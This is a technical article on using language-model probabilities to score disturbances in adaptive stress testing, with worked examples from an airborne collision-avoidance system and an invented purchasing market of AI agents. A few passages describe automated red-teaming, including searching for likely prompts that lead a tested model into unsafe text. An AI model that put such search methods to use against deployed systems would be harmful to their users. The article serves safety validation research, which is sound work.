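# Language-model likelihoods as the disturbance model in adaptive stress testing

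## Adaptive stress testing and the probabilities of a language model

Adaptive stress testing finds the most likely way for a system to fail in simulation. Researchers at NASA, Stanford and several partner institutions developed it in the 2010s to test software that keeps aircraft from colliding, and others have since applied it to self-driving cars and small drones. The method needs a probability for every disturbance it tries, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a swerve by another driver. Engineers can often get these probabilities from measurements. But when the disturbance is a piece of text, such as a customer's message or a persona description for a simulated user, there is rarely a record of how often it occurs. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so it is an obvious candidate for supplying the missing probabilities. How accurate they need to be depends on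 how the search uses them.

### The search and its reward

An adaptive stress test runs in a simulator that contains a system under test and its environment. The system under test is the one the tester wants to see fail, such as a collision avoidance program, a car's control software, or a language-model agent. The tester leaves this system unchanged and varies the environment through disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use "disturbance" for any random quantity that can influence the environment, such as wind strength or pedestrian movements. At each time step $t$, the simulator is in a state $s_t$, which covers both the system and its environment. The search chooses a disturbance $x_t$, the environment changes, the system responds, and the simulator moves to the next state. The run ends when a failure occurs or time runs out.

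The disturbance model is a probability distribution over disturbances given the current state, written $p(x \mid s)$. Testers construct it from expert knowledge or learn it from data, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain. The search then tries to solve

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E,$$

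where $E$ is the set of failure states and $T$ is the step at which the run ends. In words: among all the sequences of disturbances that end in failure, find the one whose step probabilities multiply to the largest number.

Only the disturbances contribute to that product. This assumes that all the randomness in the simulation comes from the environment, so the same disturbances from the same starting point always produce the same run, as Lipkis and Agogino (2023) state in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. A language-model agent that samples its replies at random violates this assumption unless the tester fixes the agent's random seed or treats its sampling as another disturbance.

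The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so trying them all is out of the question. Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, a family of algorithms that learn by trial which choices earn the largest total reward. Their reward has three parts:

$$R(s_t,x_t)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run has ended without a failure}\\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

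Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, a measure of how near the run came to failing. For two aircraft, $d$ is their separation at the closest point. The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so each disturbance lowers the total reward, and a less probable disturbance lowers it more.

The logarithm is there because reinforcement learning adds rewards up, whereas the objective multiplies probabilities. Since $\log ab = \log a + \log b$, the sum of the step rewards is the logarithm of the product. And since the logarithm always rises as its argument rises, the sequence with the largest sum also has the largest product. (Lee and colleagues credit the convexity of the logarithm for this step, but it needs only that the function is increasing.)

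The bonus has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty for unlikely disturbances. In an invented example, one run has three steps of probability 0.9 each and ends safely with a miss distance of 5, so it scores −0.32 for its steps and −5.32 in total. Another has three steps of probability 0.1 each and ends in failure, so it scores −6.91 plus the bonus. With a bonus of zero, the safe run scores higher and the search returns a run without a failure. With a bonus of 100, the failing run scores higher, at 93.09. Every failure earns the same bonus, mild or severe, so once the search has found one, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one.

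In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (September 2015), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues first defined a reward of zero for a failure and minus infinity for a run without one. Under that rule, a near miss scores no better than a run in which the two aircraft never come close, so the search is largely random sampling until it happens to find a failure. For their experiments, they replaced minus infinity with a large negative reward that depends on the miss distance.

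### Its first use: ACAS X

Those experiments tested a prototype of ACAS X, the next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the system then in service. Such systems track nearby aircraft and advise pilots to climb, descend or hold their course. The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not inspect, so their search controlled only the simulator's random seeds. Each seed fixes one draw from the disturbance model, and replaying a list of seeds reproduces a run exactly.

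A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' own commands, meaning how they would fly without any advice. In the two-aircraft tests, the probabilities of those commands came from the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model, a statistical model based on a large body of radar data from the whole US airspace. The rest of the simulation was deterministic, with no sensor noise and with simulated pilots who obeyed a first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three.

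Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, running 2,000 iterations on each, and found near collisions in 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Plain random sampling, given the same computing time on the two-aircraft encounters, found none. Where the search found no near collision, it may have missed one, or the starting positions may not allow one.

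In one of the failures, two aircraft crossed in altitude in the seconds before a pilot reacted, so the aircraft advised to climb began climbing from below the other. In another, three aircraft sent each other conflicting coordination messages and all received the same climb rate, a fault that the ACAS X developers already knew about. The first encounter had a likelihood of $5.3 \cdot 10^{-18}$. This is a probability density, since pilots' commands vary continuously, and Lee and colleagues use it only as a relative measure. Lipkis and Agogino consider such values meaningless even for comparison, because a density at one point leaves out all the similar failures around it. They also warn that readers can easily mistake a tiny value for exceptionally low risk.

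### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the chance of failure

Lee and colleagues point out that in many domains some failure can almost always be reached, so a search that ignored probability would find failures too easily. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid the crash. An engineer learns little about the software from such cases. Weighting the search by likelihood pushes it towards events that might actually happen in traffic.

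Likelihood filters out far-fetched failures, but $p(x \mid s)$ carries no information about whether a better system could have avoided a given failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that in practice adaptive stress testing still tended to return unavoidable failures, and to repeat the same types, until they built domain knowledge into the search.

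The same worry applies to deployed language models, since a tester who can write any prompt is much like the driver who may swerve at will. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) states that the critical question for deployment is how often a failure occurs under realistic use, rather than whether it can occur. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) apply adaptive stress testing to language-model planners that receive unreliable observations. *ASTPrompter* (2024) frames the search for likely prompts that elicit unsafe text as an adaptive stress testing problem.

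The survey by Corso and colleagues gives separate formulas for three tasks: finding failures, finding the most likely failure, and measuring how often failures happen. Here, $x$ denotes a whole sequence of disturbances.

- Falsification looks for any $x$ that leads to a failure. It needs no disturbance model.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing $x$ with the largest $p(x)$. This is what adaptive stress testing does.
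- Failure probability estimation computes $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}]$, the share of runs that would fail if disturbances arrived at their natural rates. For discrete disturbances that is the sum of $p(x)$ over every failing $x$.

Adaptive stress testing can produce failures far more often than ordinary simulation does, as the ACAS X figures show. The search found near collisions in 18 per cent of its two-aircraft encounters. A later prototype had near collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters when it was tested on almost six million simulated encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model, without an adversary choosing the disturbances. For a version of ACAS X meant for small drones, Lipkis and Agogino trained an adversary that produced failures 97 per cent of the time. Such percentages measure how well the search finds failures, and they greatly overstate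 the risk to the aircraft.

The most likely failure gives only limited information about risk. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that finding it is useful because it reveals a way of failing that engineers can then address, and because its probability is an upper bound on that of any other single failure. It does not bound the total probability of failure. For example, if the most likely failure has probability 0.001 and 200 others have probability 0.0004 each, the total is 0.081, which is 81 times the probability of the most likely failure.

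### How one wrong probability changes the answer

Koren and colleagues also warn that the method needs accurate models of all the actors in a scenario. Even small inaccuracies can matter. In an invented example, two sequences of three disturbances, A and B, both end in failure.

| Sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
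| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.000405 | −7.81 |
| A, with one step corrected | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.00033 | −8.01 |

A is three mildly unusual events in a row. B is ordinary behaviour followed by an event that happens once in 2,000 times. The search returns A because its product is about two and a half times as large. Suppose, though, that the disturbance model overstated the probability of one of A's steps threefold, and the real probability was 0.033. A's product would then fall to 0.00033, and the search should have returned B. The tester would see no sign of the error, because A is a real failure with a fairly high score. An engineer who acts on A would spend time on a run of minor irregularities when the single rare event was more pressing.

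Smaller errors have the same effect when they are all in the same direction. Overstating the probability of each of A's three steps by 36 per cent is enough to rank A wrongly above B. Over 50 steps, the limit in the ACAS X searches, an overstatement of 2 per cent per step multiplies the product by 2.7, which would also close a gap of this size.

### What a language model supplies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule: take the probability of the first token, multiply it by the probability of the second given the first, and carry on to the end. For a text of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ after a prompt $c$,

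$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the text is "The invoice is overdue", with one token for each word and token probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.08. The probability of the text is their product, 0.000024. Its log-probability is the natural logarithm of that product, −10.64 nats. People who work with language models nearly always use the log-probability because the raw product soon becomes too small for a computer to store.

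Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. For the invoice sentence it is $e^{10.64/4}$, or about 14.3, which means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick among about 14 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity averages over tokens, a short text and a long one can have the same perplexity but very different probabilities. At a perplexity of 14.3, a message of 40 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-46}$. Such probabilities are not comparable with the values in the ACAS X study, which are densities, even though an ordinary email can have a smaller value than the study's least likely encounter.

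Temperature is a number that sharpens (below 1) or flattens (above 1) the next-token distribution while the model generates text.

A base model is trained only to predict text, usually from a very large collection of documents. A post-trained model, such as a chat assistant, is a base model that its developer has trained further on instructions, preferences or rewards. This further training changes the model's probabilities as well as its behaviour. A tester may use two models at once, a generating model that produces the disturbances and a scoring model that supplies the probabilities for judging them.

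The fit with adaptive stress testing is close, at least on paper. Both multiply conditional probabilities along a sequence, and both take logarithms so as to add. If the disturbance at step $t$ is a message made of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the tester can describe the state $s_t$ in a prompt $c(s_t)$ and put

$$\log p(x_t \mid s_t) \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid c(s_t), w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

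into the third line of the reward. The rest of the method can stay as it is. All the difficulty is in the ≈ sign. On the left is the plausibility of a disturbance, meaning how probable it is in the setting where the system will be used. On the right is the probability of a string of tokens.

### What a disturbance model has to get right

The search compares whole sequences and returns the most probable one, so the disturbance model mainly needs to rank sequences correctly. Their absolute probabilities matter much less. If a model gave every disturbance a thousandth of its real probability, the result would not change among sequences of equal length. It could change among sequences of different lengths, because each extra step would reduce a sequence's probability by another factor of a thousand. But a tester who wants the probability of failure needs accurate absolute probabilities, because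 that calculation adds them up.

A model can rank single disturbances correctly and still rank sequences wrongly. In the example of A and B, suppose that a model has every step of A and the first two steps of B right, but gives B's rare event a probability of 0.002 instead of the true 0.0005. The model still ranks the individual events correctly, with 0.9 above 0.1 and the rare event last. But B's product becomes 0.00162, which is higher than A's 0.001, so the search returns the wrong sequence. The ratios between probabilities therefore have to be roughly right too, and how much error is tolerable depends on how far apart the sequences are. A leads B by only 0.90 nats, so an error by a factor of two and a half is enough to eliminate the lead. A lead of ten nats would survive an error by a factor of 20,000.

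The probabilities must also depend on the state of the simulation. The ACAS X work contains a mistake of this kind, which the example of A and B imitates. Some of the near collisions began when one aircraft, flying level, suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged that their simulation made this too likely. The real system sounds a traffic alert well before it advises a manoeuvre, and a pilot who has heard the alert is less likely to do anything abrupt. Their pilot model left out the alerts, so it gave abrupt manoeuvres the same probability whether or not the pilot would have been warned.

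A language model can condition on the state only through its prompt. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next once the state is known, which is reasonable only if the state includes everything in the past that affects the next disturbance. In a conversation, that can mean every earlier message. For example, a customer is much more likely to write "I have already paid" after an invoice than before one, but a scoring model whose prompt omits the invoice cannot assign different probabilities to the two cases.

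## Deciding what the probability is a probability of

A tester has to decide which event the probability of a text, $P(w \mid c)$, describes before using it as the probability of a disturbance, $p(x \mid s)$. It could be the chance that a particular language model writes the text, that a person writes it, or that the event described in the text happens.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a coin toss to distinguish these probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time (an illustrative figure). A model that continues the sentence "The coin landed on" reproduces how often people write "heads" there, which may have little to do with this coin. A model that has to predict the toss maximises its accuracy by answering "heads" every time, so its probability for "heads" should be close to 1, even though the chance of heads is 0.6. A tester who reads off the probability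 of the word "heads" could get any of these numbers, depending on the prompt and the model's training.

### A simulated purchasing market

In an invented market, six language-model agents buy packaging for six food manufacturers. They ask eight sellers for quotes, place orders, check deliveries and pay invoices. The six buyers together are the system under test. They fail if one of them pays for goods it never ordered, or if a factory runs out of packaging. Each seller has a language-model agent that writes to customers from the seller's records, while people at the seller decide what to quote. The state of the simulation consists of stock levels, open orders, open quotes and all messages so far.

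The tester can disturb this market with a late-delivery notice from a seller's agent, a false invoice from a fraudster, or the withdrawal of several sellers' quotes on the same morning. All three reach the buyers as text, so a language model will score them all, but the scores mean different things.

### The agent reading: a late-delivery notice

The seller's agent writes the notice by sampling one token at a time from the distribution its model computes. A tester who has the same weights, prompt and decoding settings (the rules, such as temperature, for picking each token) can compute the probability that the agent sends exactly this notice. In this case the likelihood is the true disturbance model, not an approximation. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* relies on the same fact when it treats each output as an independent draw from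 the model's distribution, with the model, prompt and decoding settings fixed.

All the settings have to match, and private reasoning complicates this. Many agents write a passage of reasoning $r$ before the message, so the probability of the notice is

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_r P(r \mid c)\,P(w \mid c, r),$$

a sum over every passage that could have come first. The likelihood after one sampled passage can be far from this sum. A tester can average it over many sampled passages, or treat the reasoning as part of the disturbance and score both together.

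The agent also only reports the delay. Something else, such as a broken-down lorry, causes it. The probability of the disturbance therefore has two factors:

$$p(\text{notice} \mid s) = p(\text{delay} \mid s)\; p(\text{wording} \mid \text{delay}, s).$$

The agent's likelihood supplies the second factor. The first has to come from delivery records or from the simulator's model of transport. If one order in 200 is late and the tester writes "this order is late" into the agent's prompt without counting the probability of the delay, the score is 5.3 nats too high.

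Very small probabilities matter under this reading because they are real frequencies. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that companies now deploy models at such a large scale that outputs too unlikely to turn up in testing will still occur. If the sellers' agents send 50 million messages a year, a notice with a probability of one in ten million will go out about five times a year.

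In *ASTPrompter*, a separately trained attacker model adds lines to a Reddit conversation, and the model under test continues it. The attacker's lines are the disturbances, and *ASTPrompter* scores them by their likelihood under the tested model. That likelihood is the right one for asking whether the tested model could lead itself into unsafe text. *ASTPrompter* also argues that likely prompts are more apt to come up in benign use, but the score supports this claim only to the extent that the tested model writes the way people do.

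The likelihood is also exact only for the simulated agents. If the real sellers use a different model, or their supplier updates it, the likelihood will not describe the agents that buyers meet.

### The writer reading: a false invoice

No one can hand the tester the weights of a fraudster. When a person writes the disturbance, the probability that the search needs is an average over possible writers,

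$$p(w \mid s) = \sum_u \pi(u)\, p(w \mid u, s),$$

where $\pi(u)$ is the share of writers of type $u$. The language model stands in for this whole population. It has absorbed some mixture of writers from its training data, in proportions that nobody chose to match the fraudsters who write to packaging buyers. Some of those fraudsters probably use language models themselves, but the tester does not know which models or which prompts, so the likelihood is still a stand-in. As with the late delivery, the rate at which false invoices arrive at all is a separate factor, which a company's fraud records might supply.

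The best evidence on how good a stand-in the language model is comes from research on users of chat assistants. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares users in 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing with 24 language-model simulators playing users with the same goals. The researchers described each user's behaviour in words, such as how the user made requests and reacted to answers, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For coding, the divergence was 0.028 between two groups of real users and 0.246, nearly nine times as large, between real users and the closest simulator. For writing, the corresponding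 figures were 0.020 and 0.411, even though the closest simulator's training data overlapped with the test conversations.

Mehri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model error. A model can give high probability to behaviour that real users rarely show, so the search returns a failure that hardly anyone would cause. It can also give low probability to behaviour that real users often show. The search then misses a likely failure because its score is too low, and the engineer sees no sign that anything was missed.

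Simulated users also tend to be too polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants on 165 customer-service-style tasks, and found the simulators too cooperative, too uniform in style and lacking in realistic frustration and ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people. If a tester scores messages with such a model, vague or irritable messages will probably get too low a probability, and agents handle those messages badly.

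The definition also needs to name a population, because what a person would write varies too much from person to person to serve as a target. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users substituted least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, and an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

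Different models assign very different likelihoods to the same messages. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of real users' messages to ChatGPT. Llama3-8b-Instruct, a post-trained assistant, had a perplexity of 26.19. UserLM-8b, which they trained to write the user's side of conversations, had a perplexity of 5.60 on the same messages, all from people whose conversations were not in its training data. That is a difference of 1.54 nats per token, or about 62 nats for a 40-token message. The difference matters because it varies between messages. It comes from features such as typos and half-stated requests, which only some messages have.

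### The event reading: withdrawn quotes

The sentence "Four sellers withdrew their quotes this morning" is the simulator's description of what people at four companies did, not something a particular person in the market wrote. The tester wants the probability of the withdrawals, but the language model gives the probability of a sentence about them, which also depends on what people choose to write about.

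Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), demonstrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appears 15 times as often as "was on time". They also compared mentions of crashes with US accident figures for 2006. The last column here gives the ratio of the two.

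| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.40 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.65 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is rough, because the texts also mention crashes from other years and countries. Still, an aeroplane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. A search that used mention counts as frequencies would overestimate the log-probability of an aeroplane crash relative to a car crash by 9.8 nats, nearly enough to cancel a ten-nat difference between two failures.

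Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to writers trying to be informative and interesting. Writers leave out what readers already expect, such as a man having two legs. They mention what people care about even when it is unsurprising, and skip trivia even when it is unusual. The bias also varies by genre, since a sports page and a financial newspaper over-report different things.

A language model need not copy these counts, because it can generalise from what it has read. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models estimated common but unmentioned events better than raw counts would, but overestimated very rare ones and so amplified the bias. This is a problem for a stress test, which deals mostly with rare events. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, later tested much larger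 models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, on the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Colours are an easy case, though, because many texts mention that bananas are yellow, whereas few record the days on which no seller withdrew a quote. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that models have trouble telling unlikely events from likely ones partly because text over-represents the unlikely ones. Experiments on plausibility can measure this difficulty.

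Better language modelling would not by itself make a model's probabilities match event frequencies. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can be perfectly calibrated on token frequencies and still give a false statement high probability, because the statement is a plausible continuation. Wagner and Abend argue that a model's completions would match event frequencies only if its training text consisted of faithful reports of events at their real rates. Newspapers do not meet this condition, but a company's order log comes closer because it also records uneventful days.

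A further difficulty is that the withdrawals happen together. Suppose each seller withdraws its quote on 2 per cent of mornings. If the sellers act independently, four particular sellers all withdraw with probability $0.02^4$, or 0.00000016. Now suppose the price of cardboard jumps on one morning in 200, and each seller then withdraws with probability 0.7. All four now withdraw with probability of about $0.005 \times 0.7^4 = 0.0012$, some 7,500 times as large. Lipkis and Agogino warn that leaving out even a small correlation between time steps can make a real failure mode undiscoverable, and a correlation between sellers within one step matters in the same way. We cannot tell from a single sentence about four withdrawals which calculation its likelihood resembles.

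Another way to get the probability of an event is to ask the model to state it. Wagner and Abend favour this because an accurate answer would then have to match the event's real chance, though they concede that the stated numbers are often poorly calibrated. Testers can also set the distribution by hand. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (De la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez, 2026) tested five multi-agent systems on banking-risk questions by adding contradictions, extra material, ambiguity and outdated information. The strength of each was drawn from a bell curve; for contradictions, the mean was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. This method clearly assigns probabilities to the strength of the stress and not to its wording, but the means are design choices, and nothing in the procedure ties them to what banks experience. For the packaging market, a year of quote records would be a better source than stated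 numbers or a hand-set distribution.

### Personas

A persona description mixes these readings. Suppose one language model plays the sales managers who decide on quotes, and a second model writes their personas. If the simulated population consists of personas drawn from the second model, that model's likelihood for a description is exact, as it was for the seller's agent. If the personas stand for the sales managers of real packaging companies, the tester needs $\pi(u)$, the share of those managers who fit the description, which the model's likelihood does not measure.

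In an invented case, 30 per cent of real sales managers are over 55, but only 6 per cent of the model's personas are. The model assigns a probability of $10^{-40}$ to one 60-token description of such a manager. Adding a sentence about the manager's garden lowers that to perhaps $10^{-55}$, though the share of real managers over 55 is still 30 per cent. Reporting bias also affects descriptions of people. Gordon and Van Durme found "brown hair" only about one and a half times as often as "red hair", which is far from the ratio in any population.

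Experiments show the same distortion in whole sets of personas. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave five models answers to a personality questionnaire and had them invent people to match. The invented people were disproportionately young, educated, white, Western and politically progressive. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) simulated US presidential elections and found that the results moved further from the real ones as the models wrote more of each persona, until every state voted Democratic in the simulation. A search that rewards likely personas would favour this narrow group.

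It is safer to estimate the two quantities separately. The tester takes the share of each type of person from population data, reweighting the personas if necessary, and uses the language model only to predict what a person of that type would write or do in the current state.

### The scoring prompt

Every likelihood so far depends on a prompt. Suppose the tester asks the model to "write a rare failure in this market". Let $R$ be the set of disturbances that fit this request. A perfect model would answer with

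$$P(w \mid R) = \frac{P(w)}{P(R)} \quad \text{for } w \text{ in } R,$$

and zero for everything else. If rare failures together have a probability of 0.001, the request makes each of them a thousand times as probable. Four withdrawn quotes with a probability of 0.0005 would score 0.5, and the search would treat them like the toss of a coin. With "write an ordinary day in this market", the same sentence would score close to zero. Real models do not follow this formula exactly, so a tester cannot simply divide the factor out again.

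Candidate disturbances can still be generated with any prompt that finds failures, including one that asks for them, but the probability from that step should not be used as the score. The scoring model should evaluate each candidate under a separate prompt that is the same for every disturbance of that kind, except for the details of the current state.

Under the agent reading, the scoring prompt has to be the agent's own, including any odd instructions in it. For the false invoice, the prompt should contain what the writer would know, namely the buyer's role and any earlier messages between the writer and the buyer. For the withdrawn quotes, the tester could present the state as an order log, with the date, the stock levels and the open quotes, and score the event as the next entry. Routine events are also more likely to appear in a log than in any other kind of text.

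A question makes a poor scoring prompt. Wagner and Abend contrast the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" with a request to name the word most likely to follow it. After the fragment, the probability of "are" should match how often writers use it there. After the request, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation, because "are" is then the correct answer. Asking "What will happen next in the market?" would similarly concentrate probability on the most likely event and leave too little for the less likely events that matter in a stress test.

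The prompt should also contain nothing about the disturbance that isn't already in the state. Naous and colleagues gave their models a short summary of each user's goal, which GPT-4o had written after reading the whole conversation. With the summary, the perplexity of UserLM-8b on real messages fell from 5.60 to 4.33. For a 40-token message, that adds about 10 nats of log-likelihood, making the message nearly 30,000 times as likely. A simulator that has to pursue a given goal can legitimately use the summary. But in a stress test, if the scoring prompt mentions "a supplier dispute about an unpaid bill", the false invoice looks likely only because the tester has announced it.

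No wording is perfectly neutral, so a sample of disturbances is worth scoring under several versions of the prompt. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) applied a similar test to 4,442 families of opinion questions. Some preferences disappeared when the question changed form, but others persisted, such as choosing the monarch when asked to name a popular butterfly. If a ranking of disturbances changes with the wording, the prompt is producing it. A ranking that stays the same may still be wrong, just as a model's consistent choice of the monarch is no evidence of how many butterflies are monarchs.

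## Testing whether likelier text describes likelier events

Even with a well-chosen scoring prompt, a language model may give the less plausible of two disturbances a higher probability. For the false invoice and the withdrawn quotes, where the model is only a stand-in, the tester therefore needs evidence that likelier text describes likelier events.

Researchers usually use minimal pairs to test whether likelier text describes likelier events. The two sentences in a pair differ in a single word or in word order, and one describes a more plausible event than the other. Researchers compute the log-probability of both sentences and measure the fraction of pairs in which the more plausible one has the higher value. Guessing would score 0.5. Since the two sentences have nearly the same words, length and style, most other influences on the probability cancel out. Most studies rely on human judgement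 to decide which event is more plausible, as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out. These judgements take the place of data on how often the events happen.

### Typical and atypical events

In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested language models on about 2,000 sentences, arranged in three kinds of pairs. Some pairs swap a person and a thing, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which makes the second event impossible. Others swap two people, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", which makes the second event only unlikely. In the rest, only the object changes, as when an actor wins an award or wins a battle. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with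 7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of pairs in which the more plausible sentence had the higher log-probability, and the share in which it had the higher human rating.

| Pairs | Mistral base | Mistral tuned | Falcon base | Falcon tuned | MPT base | MPT tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and thing swapped | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Object changed | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
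| Two people swapped | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The last row is the most relevant to a stress test, and all the models did worst on it. Both events are possible, and the two sentences use the same words with the roles swapped. A buyer cancelling on a seller differs from a seller cancelling on a buyer in the same way.

Instruction tuning lowered Mistral's accuracy on these pairs from 0.82 to 0.73. Much of the gap between base and tuned models came from sentences in the active voice. "The boy tutored the nanny" and "The nanny was tutored by the boy" describe the same event, so a drop that depends on grammatical voice is very unlikely to come from lost knowledge of which events are probable.

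An accuracy of 0.82 is also low for a search that has to pick a single failure. If there are ten less likely failures, and the model ranks the likeliest one above each with probability 0.82, then with independent errors it would rank that failure first with probability $0.82^{10}$, or about 0.14. With an accuracy of 0.95, the probability would be 0.60. The true figures would be higher, because the ten comparisons all involve the same failure and their errors are not independent, but accuracy on pairs still overstates how often the search will return the right answer.

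Newer models do better on easy pairs, but harder constructions still produce errors. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, repeated the basic comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using pairs such as digging a hole with a shovel or with a fork. The base and tuned versions of both models ranked every pair correctly, though the study had at most 25 items of each type. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested harder Turkish sentences, in which a clause could describe either of two nouns and only plausibility favoured one of them. It concludes that people succeed at this task and language models do not.

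### Asking the model which event is more plausible

Instead of reading off probabilities, a tester could simply ask the model. Kauf and colleagues tried four prompts. These were Mistral's results on the pairs that swap two people:

| Method | Guessing | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of each sentence | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?" | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
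| Definition of plausibility, then yes or no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

One of the four prompts produced the highest figure in the table, 0.84. But Falcon and MPT did no better than guessing with any of the prompts, while log-probabilities worked to some degree in every model. In 2024 that was a good argument for using log-probabilities.

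The argument is weaker for recent models. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, compared log-probabilities with prompts in 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with between 0.6 and 35 billion parameters. The task tested where emphasis belongs in a sentence, not how likely an event is. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Log-probabilities did better than chance in all 17 models and better than prompts in the small ones. In the three largest Gemma 4 models, however, a prompt that offered both sentences and asked for the better one did much better than log-probabilities.

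Pasternak suggests that this happened because models seldom write emphasis unprompted. Both sentences then have a low probability for a reason unrelated to the question, which blurs the difference between them. When the sentences are part of the prompt, the model only has to compare them. When random symbols replaced the capitals and italics, log-probabilities lost proportionally more accuracy than the forced choice did, which supports this explanation. Disturbances are also often text that models seldom write unprompted. An angry message in capitals or a garbled order form may have a very low probability because of how it looks, even if such messages are common in practice.

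A prompted choice between two sentences only ranks them, but the search needs a number to add to its reward. Prompted choices are more useful for checking the score. A tester can ask a large model which of two candidate disturbances is more plausible, repeat this for many pairs, and look closely at those where the model's answer differs from the log-probability ranking. The order of the sentences can sway the answer, so Pasternak asked every question twice, with the sentences swapped, and added up the log-probabilities of the right answers and of the wrong ones.

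### Atypical and impossible events

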